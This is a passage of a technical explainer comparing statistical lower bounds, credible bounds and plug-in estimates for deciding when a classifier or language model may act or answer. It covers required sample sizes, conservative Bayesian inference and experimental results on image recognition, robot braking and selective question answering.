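No single window length suits every part of the score range. Suppose the 500 cases nearest to position k all succeeded, while the 1,500 below them include 20 failures. A window of 2,000 gives a bound of about 0.9835, and a window of 500 gives 0.991. But an engineer can't simply compute the bound for many windows and keep the highest, because the highest bound exceeds the true probability more often than any single window's bound does.

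Allikivi and colleagues' second method, max-cp, corrects for this choice. It computes the Clopper–Pearson bound for every window of 100 to 2,000 cases ending at position k and takes the maximum. It then treats this maximum as a test result, just as the basic method treats the number of successes. For each of many candidate probabilities, it simulates thousands of sequences of 2,000 cases and records the maximum for each sequence. The final bound is the candidate for which the observed maximum falls at the 99th percentile of the simulated values.

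The theorem applies to any statistic, not just a count, that never decreases when a failure is changed into a success. The maximum has this property, so the theorem covers this method.

Dividing δ by the number of windows, as Park and colleagues do with bins, would be simpler, but with 1,901 windows it would reduce the bound for 2,000 straight successes from 0.9977 to 0.9939. Max-cp keeps the bound at 0.9977 because the maximum reaches its highest possible value only when all 2,000 cases succeed, so the chance of that result is the same as in the basic method. The simulation is slow, but the engineer has to run it only once for each choice of window range and δ.

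### The lower output of a Venn–Abers predictor

*Venn-Abers Predictors* (2012) introduced a method that also returns two probabilities for each new case, but the smaller one is not necessarily a valid lower bound. *Large-scale probabilistic prediction with and without validity guarantees* (Vovk, Petej and Fedorova, 2015) describes a faster version that uses a separate calibration set. This version adds the new case to the calibration set labelled as a failure, applies isotonic calibration, and takes the value at the new case's score as the lower output, p₀. It then repeats the process with the new case labelled as a success to get the upper output, p₁.

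Vovk and colleagues prove that the output matching the true label, p₁ if the case succeeds and p₀ if it fails, is perfectly calibrated. This holds because the new case, with its correct label, is another draw from the same source as the calibration cases, and each isotonic step equals the average label of the cases in it. Nobody knows the label in advance, so nobody knows which output to use. The theorem does not limit how often p₀ is above the calibrated probability.

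In practice, p₀ behaves like a point estimate. If all 1,000 calibration cases have the same score as the new case and 999 succeeded, then p₀ is 999/1,001, or 0.9980, and p₁ is 1,000/1,001, or 0.9990. The Clopper–Pearson lower bound is 0.9934, the 1% quantile of Beta(999, 2), whereas p₀ is the mean of that distribution. If the true probability were 0.997, p₀ would exceed it in 42% of calibration sets.

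Allikivi and colleagues likewise conclude that the lower output of a simplified version is not cautious enough, because adding one failure hardly changes the fitted curve. *Generalized Venn and Venn-Abers Calibration with Applications in Conformal Prediction* (2025) explains that the gap between p₀ and p₁ shrinks towards zero as the calibration set grows. A narrow gap therefore shows only that one more label would barely change the estimate, not that the estimate is unlikely to be too high.

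Even the original guarantee requires the new case to come from the same source as the calibration set. *Robust lane-change intention anticipation under uncertainty based on a recursive Bayesian filtering* (2026) uses the pair of outputs to predict whether drivers will change lanes, but notes that the guarantee does not strictly apply there. It presents the interval as a useful way to communicate uncertainty.

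### Bayesian credible bounds

The Bayesian method starts with a prior, a distribution of beliefs about the probability before seeing the data, and updates it with the calibration set. With a uniform prior, s successes in n cases give the posterior distribution Beta(s + 1, n − s + 1). Its 1% quantile is a lower credible bound, which means that, given the prior and the data, one should be 99% sure that the calibrated probability is higher.

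For 999 successes in 1,000, the credible bound is the 1% quantile of Beta(1000, 2), and the Clopper–Pearson bound is the 1% quantile of Beta(999, 2). Both are 0.9934. Allikivi and colleagues object that credible bounds depend on the prior, which nobody knows. With a uniform prior and this much data, the objection matters little in practice.

The choice of prior matters more when data are scarce. Another common default, the Jeffreys prior, gives extra weight to probabilities near 0 and 1. After 50 successes in 50 cases, it gives a 95% credible bound of 0.9625, compared with 0.943 from the uniform prior and 0.942 from Clopper and Pearson's method. A group with a true probability of 0.96 has 50 straight successes 13% of the time, and the Jeffreys bound is then too high. The bound is wrong less often at other true probabilities. A credible bound's error rate matches its stated level only when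 averaged over true probabilities drawn from the prior.

Allikivi and colleagues also discuss reliably calibrated isotonic regression, which computes credible intervals for isotonic steps and merges steps whose intervals are too wide. They point out that this method gives every case in a step the same bound. Changing the prior would not solve this, since Clopper–Pearson bounds have the same problem.

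### What "guaranteed" means

These methods offer different guarantees, and all of them assume that new cases come from the same source as the calibration set.

| Method | Quantity below which the bound should lie | Limit on how often the bound is too high | Further assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clopper–Pearson, one group | The group's calibrated probability | A fraction δ of calibration sets | The group was chosen without looking at the labels |
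| Park and colleagues' bins | The average in each bin | A fraction δ of calibration sets, counting an error in any bin | The bins were chosen in advance |
| Allikivi and colleagues' windows, including max-cp | The calibrated probability at one position | A fraction δ of calibration sets | The calibrated probability never falls as the score rises |
| Venn–Abers lower output | None | None | None |
| Credible bound | The calibrated probability | A fraction δ, averaged over the prior | The prior is right |

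Except for the credible bound, δ describes the procedure over repeated calibration sets. If 1,000 engineers each drew their own calibration set and computed a 99% bound for the same group, we would expect at most about ten of the bounds to be too high. Any particular bound is either too high or not, and the 99% isn't the probability that it is right.

A 95% lower bound can be too high in at most 5% of all tests, yet too high much more often among the models that score best. Suppose that 99% of the models a company tests have a calibrated probability of 0.90 in their top score group, and 1% have one of 0.999. The company tests each model on 50 cases and computes a 95% lower bound. Over all the tests, the bound is too high 3.3% of the time, within the 5% limit. Models that get all 50 cases right receive a bound of 0.942, but 35% of them have a true probability of 0.90. A Bayesian who knew the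 mix of models would take this into account.

Allikivi and colleagues' guarantee applies to each position separately, not to all positions at once. At any position chosen in advance, the bound has at most a 1% chance of being too high, so averaged over many calibration sets, at most 1% of positions have a bound that is too high. However, the errors tend to cluster because neighbouring windows of 2,000 cases share 1,999 cases. Most calibration sets may give no errors while an unlucky one gives many. In one of their simulated sets, up to 17% of the bounds were too high.

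Dimitriadis and colleagues' method gives bounds that hold for every score at once. It divides δ among all possible windows, with separate shares for upper and lower bounds. With 10,000 different scores, δ is divided by about 100 million, and the lower bound from 2,000 straight successes falls from 0.9977 to 0.9886. Rounding the scores reduces the number of windows and usually tightens the bounds, but they still recommend at least 5,000 cases.

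Some guarantees hold only on average over both calibration sets and new cases. Gupta and Ramdas call these marginal, in contrast to conditional guarantees, which hold for every predicted value at once. A marginal guarantee with a 1% error rate could hold even if the bounds were always too high for the top-scoring 1% of cases. A system that acts only on its highest scores may act only on those cases.

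The guarantees also require the engineer to fix the size of the calibration set in advance. An engineer who keeps labelling cases until the bound passes the threshold gets many chances to benefit from a lucky run. Gupta, Podkopaev and Ramdas provide wider intervals that hold at every sample size at once, so the engineer can stop at any time.

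## How much data does each approach need before it permits action?

Under the lower-bound rule, a small calibration set rules out action no matter how good the record is. After n successes in n cases, the bound is the value of p for which p^n = δ. It reaches the action threshold t once t^n is no larger than δ, which gives a minimum sample size of

n ≥ ln δ / ln t.

At 95% confidence and t = 0.99, the minimum is 299 cases, all of them successes. For thresholds near one, the formula is close to 3/(1 − t), because −ln 0.05 is almost exactly 3. This is the rule of three: if an event has not happened in n trials, 3/n is an approximate 95% upper limit on its probability. Tuyl, Gerlach and Mengersen trace the rule to the one-sided Clopper–Pearson limit in *The Rule of Three, its Variants and Extensions* (2009).

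Point estimates reach the confidence threshold with less data than conservative estimates do. The observed frequency can reach it after one case. The posterior mean needs more cases, and how many more depends on the prior.

| Action threshold | Observed frequency | Mean, Jeffreys prior | Mean, uniform prior (Laplace) | 95% lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 1 | 4 | 8 | 29 |
| 0.95 | 1 | 9 | 18 | 59 |
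| 0.99 | 1 | 49 | 98 | 299 |
| 0.999 | 1 | 499 | 998 | 2,995 |

When a record has no failures, each of these estimates is equivalent to a lower bound at a lower confidence level. A group with a true success rate of exactly 0.99 produces 98 straight successes 37% of the time, so acting after 98 successes is equivalent to using a 63% lower bound. The equivalent confidence level is 39% for the Jeffreys prior and 1% for the observed frequency.

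### Failures, bins and rare scores

At 0.99, the lower-bound rule requires 299 cases with no failures, 473 with one or 628 with two. *CORE-RL* (2026), which tests trained control policies by running them, gives corresponding figures for a looser standard. Showing with 90% confidence that the failure rate is at most 5% takes 45 runs with no failures, 77 with one or 105 with two. Dividing δ over ten bins, as Park and colleagues do, raises the lower-bound rule's requirement at 0.99 with no failures from 299 cases to 528 in each bin.

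These counts include only cases with the score in question. If one image in ten scores high enough for the car to speed up, collecting 299 such cases takes about 2,990 labelled images. *One Score, Two Decisions* (2026) makes this calculation for a system that diagnoses rare diseases. Certifying an error rate of at most 20% with 90% confidence would take about 2,660 answered cases, or about 26,600 patients, since the system answers for only 10% of them. A limit of 30% would need only about 50 answered cases, because the requirement climbs steeply as the limit approaches the system's actual error rate.

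Similar cases also provide less information than independent ones. In the same work, the system tended to be either right on all the patients with a given disease or wrong on all of them, so its cases were only about as informative as one-third as many independent cases.

A clean record of 299 outputs can also be weaker evidence than it seems. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, compares how likely such a record is under an acceptable harm rate and under an unacceptable rate twice as high. If the rates are 0.5% and 1%, 299 harmless outputs multiply the odds in favour of the lower rate by about 4.5, and 458 are needed to multiply them by ten. If the rates are 0.05% and 0.1%, even 520 harmless outputs improve the odds by only about 30%. An acceptable system also fails sometimes, so it too will often fail to produce a long clean record.

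### How much the prior matters

The uniform and Jeffreys priors are both standard ways to express ignorance, yet one requires twice as many cases as the other. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems* (Winkler, Smith and Fryback, 2002) shows how much the choice of prior can change the estimated risk when a record contains no failures. In its example, 167 patients have received a new X-ray contrast agent without a serious reaction. The old agent caused such reactions in 0.15% of patients. The rule of three puts the new agent's risk at no more than 1.8%. Priors that are symmetric around one half, like the uniform and Jeffreys priors, give 95% upper limits from 1.8% down to almost zero, depending on how much weight they put on the extremes.

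Winkler and colleagues object that none of these priors is believable. Each is symmetric, so it assigns a 50% chance that the new agent harms more than half of the patients who receive it. They suggest a prior with a mean of 0.15%, the old agent's risk, and a 95% chance that the new risk is below 0.75%. After the 167 patients, the expected risk is 0.022% and the upper limit is 0.11%.

With that prior, however, the expected probability of no reaction is 0.9985 before anyone has received the new agent, so a plug-in rule at t = 0.99 would permit its use with no data on it. That is reasonable if the two agents really are alike, but 167 cases without a reaction can hardly show whether they are. Winkler and colleagues argue that an analyst should be candid about what is known instead of deliberately pessimistic, but this works only if the analyst has relevant knowledge. A maker of contrast agents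 has decades of records on similar products, while the engineer of a new image model may have little comparable experience with its top scores.

The choice between the standard priors stops mattering after fairly few cases. At t = 0.99, 50 successes in 50 cases permit action under the Jeffreys prior but not under the uniform prior. With 299 cases, the observed frequency and both posterior means permit action only if there are two or fewer failures.

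### The two errors side by side

The next table shows the chance that each rule makes the wrong decision about a score group at t = 0.99. The figure in brackets is the expected loss per decision, compared with always choosing correctly, for G = 1 and L = 99. The plug-in rule uses the observed frequency, and the lower-bound rule uses a 95% confidence bound.

| True probability | Right decision | Plug-in rule, 50 cases | Lower-bound rule, 50 cases | Plug-in rule, 299 cases | Lower-bound rule, 299 cases |
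|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.999 | Act | 5% (0.04) | 100% (0.90) | 0.4% (0.003) | 26% (0.23) |
| 0.995 | Act | 22% (0.11) | 100% (0.50) | 19% (0.09) | 78% (0.39) |
| 0.98 | Abstain | 36% (0.36) | 0% (0) | 6% (0.06) | 0.2% (0.002) |
| 0.95 | Abstain | 8% (0.31) | 0% (0) | 0% (0) | 0% (0) |

With 50 cases, the lower-bound rule never acts, so it makes no wrongful actions but misses every good group. It needs at least 299 cases to act, and with 299 it acts only if every case is a success. A group with a true success rate of 0.995 meets that condition 22% of the time. With 473 cases, the rule allows one failure. It then accepts 92% of groups at 0.999 and 32% of groups at 0.995. Raising the 32% to 80% takes about 1,900 cases.

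The plug-in rule loses less than the lower-bound rule when a group's true probability is above 0.99, and more when it is below. Which rule has the smaller average loss therefore depends on the share of groups above 0.99. Suppose every group's true probability is either 0.999 or 0.98. With 50 cases, the lower-bound rule has the smaller average loss if fewer than 30% of the groups are at 0.999, and the plug-in rule does otherwise. With 299 cases, the threshold is 20%.

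More data can also change which rule has the lower average loss. If the true probabilities are spread evenly between 0.9 and 1, the average loss with 50 cases is 0.22 for the plug-in rule and 0.05 for the lower-bound rule. With 299 cases, it is 0.016 for the plug-in rule and 0.028 for the lower-bound rule. Most of the plug-in rule's loss at 50 cases comes from using the observed frequency. With the Laplace estimate, the plug-in rule, like the lower-bound rule, would never act with only 50 cases.

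A decision-maker who knows nothing about the mix can choose the rule with the smallest worst-case regret, the standard that Rothblum and Yona apply to cut-offs. *Systemic Methodological Dysfunction in Statistical Research for Clinical Decisions* (2026) recommends this standard for choosing between medical treatments. It reports that, in common settings, choosing the treatment with the better average result in the trial comes close to the smallest possible worst-case regret. The plug-in rule comes close here too. With 299 cases, its largest expected loss is 0.11, compared with 0.42 for the lower-bound rule.

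The lower-bound rule's largest loss from wrongly acting is 0.006, about a seventieth of its largest loss from wrongly abstaining. Someone who chose this rule by comparing worst cases would have to regard a loss from acting as about 70 times as bad as an equal loss from abstaining, on top of the 99-to-1 ratio already included in the threshold. *Producing Policy Recommendations* (2026) gives comparable factors for normally distributed results, about 102 for a test at the 5% level and about 970 at the 1% level. Few people who choose 95% or 99% confidence out of habit would endorse those weights if they were told about them.

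### Getting a bound from fewer cases

The figure of 299 assumes the exact Clopper–Pearson bound. Many guarantees in machine learning rest instead on Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far an observed average is likely to be from the true one. It makes the same allowance for chance whether the true rate is 0.5 or 0.999, although observed frequencies vary much less near one. With no failures, it needs

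n ≥ ln(1/δ) / (2(1 − t)²),

which is 14,979 cases at t = 0.99 and 95% confidence. Zhou and Wang (2026), in *False Sense of Safety in Selective Signal Classification*, compared the two bounds with 200 simulated calibration cases, limits on the accepted-error rate of 5%, 10% and 20%, and three overall rates of errors. Hoeffding's bound accepted nothing in eight of the nine settings. In one of those eight, with a 10% limit, the exact bound accepted 54.5% of cases and never exceeded the limit in 100 trials. At the 5% limit, even the exact bound accepted almost nothing. A cut-off chosen by observed frequency accepted far more there but exceeded the limit in 49% to 73% of trials.

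Testing cut-offs in a fixed order also reduces the data needed. An engineer who compares 100 cut-offs on the same calibration set normally has to divide δ among them. She can instead test each at the full δ if she starts with the strictest and stops at the first one that fails. This procedure approves an unsafe cut-off only if the first unsafe one it tests passes, which happens with probability at most δ. For the exact bound at t = 0.99 and 95% confidence, the minimum number of cases needed when there are no failures falls from 757 to 299. However, the strictest cut-off may accept too few cases to pass any test on its accepted-error rate, so the order should begin at one likely to accept several hundred.

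In *Cross-Domain Uncertainty Quantification for Selective Prediction*, Basu (2026) measured how such choices affect a digital assistant that reuses stored responses. The assistant classifies each request and, if confident enough, replies with a stored response instead of calling a slower, more expensive language model. With a 10% limit and 90% confidence, Hoeffding's bound with a divided δ permitted no reuse until the calibration set had 400 requests. With the tests in a fixed order, the same bound permitted reuse on 62% of requests with 150 calibration requests.

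Basu compared nine kinds of bound, two of them deliberately stricter to allow for changing conditions or for the worst-hit cases. The table gives acceptance rates at 90% confidence for the main bounds on two sets of requests, MASSIVE (549 calibration cases) and NyayaBench (134).

| Bound | MASSIVE, 1% limit | MASSIVE, 5% limit | NyayaBench, 5% limit | NyayaBench, 10% limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
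| Hoeffding, δ divided | None | None | None | None |
| Hoeffding, fixed order | None | 51.5% | None | 3.4% |
| Clopper–Pearson, fixed order | 48.5% | 83.9% | 5.5% | 18.5% |
| Betting, fixed order | 6.0% | 83.9% | 5.5% | 18.5% |
| Betting, with help from MASSIVE | – | – | 6.9% | 18.5% |

The limits in this table apply to the share of all requests that are both accepted and wrong, so the error rate among accepted requests can be much higher. At an acceptance rate of 18.5%, a 10% limit allows 54% of accepted requests to be wrong. At an acceptance rate of 3.4%, the limit would be met even if every accepted request were wrong. The measured error rates were far lower than these worst cases, but the guarantee does not ensure that, so it cannot support a rule that each action be right with probability 0.99.

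The betting bounds in the table come from imagining a gambler who tests whether the error rate could be as high as 1%. The gambler starts with 1 unit of money and bets on each prediction being correct, at odds that are fair if the error rate is exactly 1%. If the true rate is 1% or more, the money does not grow on average, so it has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20 units. If it reaches 20, the engineer can rule out a 1% error rate with 95% confidence. A gambler who stakes everything each time gets there after 299 correct predictions in a row, the same number as Clopper–Pearson requires, but loses all the money at the first error. Staking half each time lets the gambler survive errors but raises the number of consecutive correct predictions needed to 595.

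Basu describes betting bounds as provably tighter than Clopper–Pearson. Zhou and Wang disagree for cases that are either right or wrong, because the Clopper–Pearson bound is already exact there. With a true error rate of 10% and 200 cases, their average upper bounds were 0.143 for Clopper–Pearson, 0.156 for betting and 0.187 for Hoeffding. Basu's own results at the 1% limit support their view, since 48.5% of requests were accepted with Clopper–Pearson and 6.0% with betting. Basu's betting method never stakes more than about half, which may explain part of that gap. Betting is more useful when errors vary in severity, or when an engineer wants to check the result after every new case.

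An engineer with few labels for one task may have many for a related one. Basu uses the error rate on MASSIVE to choose the gambler's first stakes on NyayaBench. If the two tasks differ, the stakes are poor and the bound is looser, but the guarantee still holds because the odds remain fair. Using MASSIVE raised the acceptance rate at the 5% limit only from 5.5% to 6.9%, and did not change it at higher limits. Basu reports a 5.4-fold improvement at the 10% limit, but that is relative to Hoeffding's bound, and the plain Clopper–Pearson bound does equally well without MASSIVE.

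Choosing better test cases can help more. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) observes that language models' errors cluster in certain kinds of problem, and trains a sampler to draw more of those problems. The results then need reweighting to reflect ordinary use. Kaur makes a related point about deliberate attempts to provoke harmful outputs. If a test succeeds against 90% of unsafe systems and 10% of safe ones, one failed attempt provides as much evidence of safety as about 4,400 ordinary prompts do when harm is rare. The test provides no evidence if it succeeds equally often against safe and unsafe systems.

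### Assuming only part of a prior

Engineers often know something about a system before testing it, but not enough to write down a full prior. Conservative Bayesian inference, which researchers at City, University of London and elsewhere developed for safety-critical software, uses only the prior beliefs that engineers can defend. For example, an engineer might be 90% sure that the failure rate is below one in a thousand. Infinitely many priors fit that belief, and the method finds the one that gives the least favourable conclusion given the test results.

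Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, ask how many miles self-driving cars must drive without a fatality to show, with 95% confidence, that they are at least as safe as human drivers. The classical answer, from a RAND study, is 275 million. Their conservative answer is 69 million if the assessor is already 90% sure that the cars are a hundred times safer than human drivers, and 476 million if the assessor is only 10% sure.

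The calculation is short for a clean record. Let θ be the prior confidence that a score group's calibrated probability is at least some goal g above the threshold t. Under the worst prior, a share θ of the belief sits exactly at g, the least impressive value allowed. The rest sits just below t, where bad groups are hardest to tell from good ones. After n successes, the confidence that the probability is at least t is

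θgⁿ / (θgⁿ + (1 − θ)tⁿ).

With g = 0.999 and t = 0.99, this gives the middle column below. The last column uses a weaker requirement, that the expected probability be at least 0.99 under every prior that fits the assessor's statement.

| Prior confidence in at least 0.999 | Failure-free cases for 95% confidence in at least 0.99 | Failure-free cases for an expected probability of at least 0.99 |
|---|---|---|
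| 90% | 83 | 4 |
| 50% | 326 | 31 |
| 10% | 569 | 122 |

So the gap between bounds and estimates remains even when both take the worst case over priors. In the first row, four cases are enough only because the assessor was already 90% confident, and that confidence needs support from design reviews, simulations or the record of similar systems.

A single failure removes most of this advantage. If no group can do better than one failure in a million and prior confidence is 90%, one observed failure raises the middle figure from 83 cases to about 990, compared with 473 for the ordinary lower bound. The increase is large because the worst prior now puts all the favourable belief on nearly perfect groups, which almost never fail, so a failure is strong evidence against that belief.

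Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, find that conservative assessment can require much more data even when no failures occur. With a uniform prior, a safety system must handle 4,602 demands successfully before the chance that it will handle the next 46 reaches about 99%. When the assessor specifies that prior only over three broad ranges, the worst case requires between about 39,000 and 47,000 successes, depending on the ranges' boundaries. With some choices of range, after one failure no number of later successes is enough to support the claim.

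No single prior is the most cautious for every question. In the first row of the table above, the worst prior for 95% confidence puts the doubtful 10% of belief just below 0.99, while the worst prior for the expected probability after four cases puts it near 0.79. Zhao and colleagues warn that using the worst prior for one question to answer another always errs towards optimism.

Winkler and colleagues describe a medical case in which a cautious estimate of a test's false-positive rate made a rare metabolic disorder look less likely. A newborn was the first to test positive after about 13,000 correct negatives. Her chance of having the disorder was 1.8% when calculated with the rule of three's upper limit for the false-positive rate, and 5.3% when calculated with the expected rate.

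Conservative Bayesian inference can also use evidence from a related system, such as an earlier version of the same car. Suppose the earlier version has driven the 69 million fatality-free miles it needed. If the assessor is certain that the new version is at least as safe, the new version needs no further miles. At 99% certainty it needs about 19 million, and at 80% about 170 million, which is more than the old version needed.

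## What has caution cost in experiments?

Using a lower bound causes a loss when it makes a system refuse a case worth acting on or stake too little on it. Researchers have measured this loss as forgone winnings in a simulation, extra computing time in image recognition, and unanswered questions for language models. The loss was usually moderate, but most of the experiments tolerated error rates of 5% or more, where bounds are easiest to satisfy.

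### A simulation with known probabilities

Allikivi and colleagues tested their lower bounds, which had a failure probability of 1%, in the same simulation where they found ordinary calibration too high about half the time. It used 100 true curves between 0.9 and 1, with 500 calibration sets of 10,000 cases for each curve. A program drew each curve by assigning a random value to a random position, then repeating the step on either side until every position had a value. The researchers applied 22 versions of eight methods to every calibration set, which gave 1.1 million fitted curves.

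Neighbouring windows share most of their cases, so the researchers checked only one random position in each calibration set. The table shows how often the estimate at that position was above the true probability. The last column shows the result after two adjustments that can only lower an estimate. One caps estimates at 0.9977, the highest value a window of 2,000 cases allows, and the other removes dips.

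| Method | Too high, before adjustment | Too high, after adjustment |
|---|---|---|
| Windowed bound | 0.19% | 0.007% |
| Windowed bound, max-cp version | 0.63% | 0.007% |
| Clopper–Pearson bound on each isotonic step | 2.0% | 0.68% |
| Clopper–Pearson bound on merged isotonic steps | 8.9% | 8.5% |
| Lower output of simplified Venn–Abers | 40% | 39% |
| Logistic calibration | 50% | 49% |
| Beta calibration | 51% | 46% |
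| Isotonic calibration | 55% | 49% |

Before adjustment, only the two windowed methods stayed within the permitted 1%. The basic version was too high about a fifth as often as its guarantee allows, so it is more cautious than necessary. Max-cp comes closer to the limit. The bound on isotonic steps is often too high for a step's lowest-scored cases, and merging steps probably makes this worse because the curve can rise more within a wider step.

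The researchers also looked at whole curves. After adjustment, more than 99% of the curves fitted with either windowed method had no position where the bound was too high.

To measure the effect of caution on outcomes, Allikivi and colleagues let each estimate set the car's risk level and calculated the expected outcome from the true probability. For each fitted curve, they recorded the mean outcome and the first percentile, the outcome that all but the worst 1% of positions exceed. The first percentile was never negative with the windowed bounds. The bound on isotonic steps did no better on this measure than logistic or beta calibration, although it was too high far less often. They suggest that its rare errors were very large.

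Caution lowered the mean outcome. Without the cap, the ordinary calibration methods had higher mean outcomes on some calibration sets and disastrous ones on others. The windowed bounds had lower means than the bounds on isotonic steps. When every method had the same cap, the means were quite similar.

Allikivi and colleagues show the outcomes only in charts, but a simple calculation gives an idea of their size. With l = 2 and a true probability of 0.999, the best stake yields 249.5. The highest bound a window of 2,000 cases can give is 0.9977, which leads to a stake of 217 and an outcome of about 170, so about a third of the possible gain is lost even with a perfect record. If the true probability is 0.99, an estimate of 0.999 yields about −2,000, while an estimate capped at 0.9977 yields about −256. A simple ceiling therefore prevents most of the damage without any confidence calculation,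 which fits the finding that the ordinary methods improved greatly once they were given a ceiling.

The simulation's design favours the windowed bounds because every simulated curve rises with the score, as the bounds require, and the stakes grow without limit. The simulation does not show how much would be lost by using the same bounds to choose between acting and abstaining when the stakes are fixed.

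### Faster image recognition and a safer robot

Park and colleagues tested their bounds on two practical tasks. The first was to speed up a large neural network that classifies ImageNet photographs. They added an early exit a quarter of the way through the network. If the early guess scores high enough, the system uses it and skips the remaining computation.

The cut-off had to keep the error rate within two percentage points of the full network's, with a failure probability of 0.1%. The full network misclassified 22.32% of the 10,000 test images, so the limit was 24.32%. The researchers chose each cut-off using 20,000 calibration images.

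| Basis for the cut-off | Error rate | Computation saved | GPU time saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw scores, at face value | 22.34% | 16% | 40% |
| Rescaled scores, at face value | 22.22% | 13% | 39% |
| Observed frequencies | 24.54% | 41% | 60% |
| Clopper–Pearson bounds | 23.26% | 32% | 55% |

The bounds saved nine percentage points less computation than observed frequencies did and left about half of the permitted extra error unused, but they stayed within the limit. Observed frequencies exceeded it by 0.22 points. That excess could be chance in a test of 10,000 images, but a rule set to hit a limit exactly should often land slightly above it. Taking the scores at face value was even more cautious than using the bounds. It used almost none of the permitted extra error and saved half as much computation or less.

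The second task was to stop a simulated robot from hitting furniture. The robot's existing control policy was safe in about 30% of runs. Park and colleagues trained a network to predict from camera images whether the robot could still stop safely, and the robot braked when the predicted danger passed a cut-off. The limit was a collision in 10% of runs, with a 1% allowed probability of exceeding that limit.

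Using the bounds kept the collision rate within the limit, but the robot reached its goal in fewer runs. Using observed frequencies also met the limit, with about the same success rate. A fixed cut-off of 0.5 did not, and a cut-off equal to the permitted collision rate failed when the limit was 3%.

The bounds and the observed frequencies agreed, as expected with 20,000 calibration runs. If about 14,000 of those runs included an unsafe moment, the bounds add only about 0.7 of a percentage point to an estimated collision rate near 10%. Caution sacrificed almost nothing but also had little to prevent, because data were plentiful and the limit was loose.

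### Three guarantees for language models

Language models that answer only when confident allow a closer comparison, because researchers have applied several rules to the same answers. Each rule uses a calibration set to choose a cut-off on a confidence score and is meant to keep the accepted-error rate below a limit α, but the rules differ in what they guarantee about that limit.

The strictest is a high-probability guarantee. If R is the true accepted-error rate at the chosen cut-off, then

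P(R ≤ α) ≥ 1 − δ,

where the probability is over calibration sets. Wang, Duan and colleagues (2025), in *COIN*, offer this guarantee. Their method computes an upper Clopper–Pearson bound on the error rate at each cut-off and picks the most permissive cut-off whose bound, like the bounds at all stricter cut-offs, is within α.

A guarantee in expectation limits only an average:

E[accepted errors] / E[accepted answers] ≤ α.

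The averages are taken over both calibration sets and new questions. *LEC* (Wang, Aniri and colleagues, 2026) aims for a limit on this kind of average. *Asymptotic Risk Calibration for Selective Question Answering* gives an asymptotic guarantee, which means the same limit is assured only as the size of the calibration set approaches infinity. It is not assured for a calibration set of any particular size.

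Suppose half of all calibration sets lead to a cut-off with an accepted-error rate of 2%, and the other half lead to one with a rate of 8%. If both cut-offs accept the same number of answers, the average rate is 5%, so the system meets an average limit of 5%. But it fails a high-probability guarantee at the same limit for any δ below one half, because half of the calibration sets lead to a rate above 5%.

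The guarantee operators need depends on how often they recalibrate the system. If a company draws a new calibration set every week, its good and bad weeks average out. But a company that calibrates only once may make 80,000 errors per million accepted answers instead of 50,000, and a guarantee that holds only on average across calibration sets doesn't protect it from that.

The rules behind the first two guarantees are easy to compare. If a cut-off accepts k calibration answers and e of them are wrong, LEC permits the cut-off when

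(e + 1)/k ≤ α.

This is nearly the Laplace estimate of the error rate, (e + 1)/(k + 2), so LEC is close to a plug-in rule applied to all the accepted answers together. With a limit of 1% and no errors, LEC needs 100 accepted calibration answers, compared with 299 for a 95% Clopper–Pearson bound.

### How many correct answers each rule keeps

The COIN experiments tested five language models with 3 to 14 billion parameters on CommonsenseQA, which is multiple-choice, and TriviaQA, which asks for short free-form answers. Wang and colleagues set δ to 5%, calibrated on half of the questions and repeated the split 100 times. The average accepted-error rate stayed below the limits they tested, even when they calibrated on only a tenth of the data.

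On CommonsenseQA, with a 15% error limit, COIN kept 85% of Qwen2.5-14B's correct answers, while an earlier method, conformal alignment, kept 49%. At a 19% limit, COIN kept every correct answer.

In one COIN result, with Vicuna-13B and a 25% limit on the error rate, the looser Hoeffding bound kept 92% of the correct answers and the exact Clopper–Pearson bound kept 79%. This is surprising because a looser bound can't accept more answers than a tighter one at the same limit. The scoring probably explains it, because a split counted as zero if its error rate on the test questions exceeded the limit. Clopper–Pearson cut-offs allow error rates closer to the limit, so ordinary variation between test sets pushes the error rate over it more often.

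The LEC experiments compare an average rule with a Clopper–Pearson bound on eight models and 500 random splits. The table shows the percentage of correct TriviaQA answers each rule kept for six of the models.

| Model | Bound, 5% limit | LEC, 5% limit | Bound, 10% limit | LEC, 10% limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | None | None | 56.9 | 65.1 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 23.8 | 27.1 | 52.2 | 60.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 39.1 | 48.9 | 83.3 | 88.5 |
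| Qwen2.5-14B | 62.4 | 71.9 | 99.9 | 100 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 71.4 | 75.4 | 94.0 | 96.1 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 99.4 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

Among the models that could meet the limit, using the bound reduced the share of correct answers kept by an average of 6 percentage points at a 5% limit and 3.7 points at a 10% limit. At 20%, there was no reduction, because every model could answer every question within the limit. The choice of model mattered far more than the choice of rule. At the 5% limit, replacing Qwen2.5-3B with Llama-3.1-70B raised the share kept under the bound from 24% to 99%.

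LEC accepts more answers by letting its error rate run closer to the limit. With Qwen2.5-3B on TriviaQA, the error rate among accepted answers averaged 9.9% for LEC and 8.8% for the bound. With OpenChat-3.5 on CommonsenseQA and a 5% limit, LEC averaged 4.97%.

Questions that one model refuses can be passed to another. On CommonsenseQA with a 5% limit, LEC let Qwen2.5-3B answer 20.3% of the questions. When Wang and colleagues passed the refused questions to Llama-3.1-8B and calibrated both models' cut-offs together, the pair answered 33.9%. Llama-3.1-8B answered 33.4% on its own, so most of the gain came from using the better model.

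### How often a single calibration set exceeds the limit

A method whose average error rate is below the limit can still exceed it with a particular calibration set. *Asymptotic Risk Calibration for Selective Question Answering* reports how often the error rate on the test questions exceeded a 15% limit over 100 random splits. The questions come from CoQA, which contains conversations about short passages, and MedMCQA, which contains multiple-choice medical questions. The next table shows results averaged over two models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. A-CRC-QA is the paper's asymptotic method, which resembles LEC but also requires every stricter cut-off to pass.

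| Rule | CoQA: error rate | CoQA: acceptance rate | CoQA: splits over the limit | MedMCQA: error rate | MedMCQA: acceptance rate | MedMCQA: splits over the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Observed frequency | 16.4% | 58.6% | 64% | 16.7% | 64.3% | 69% |
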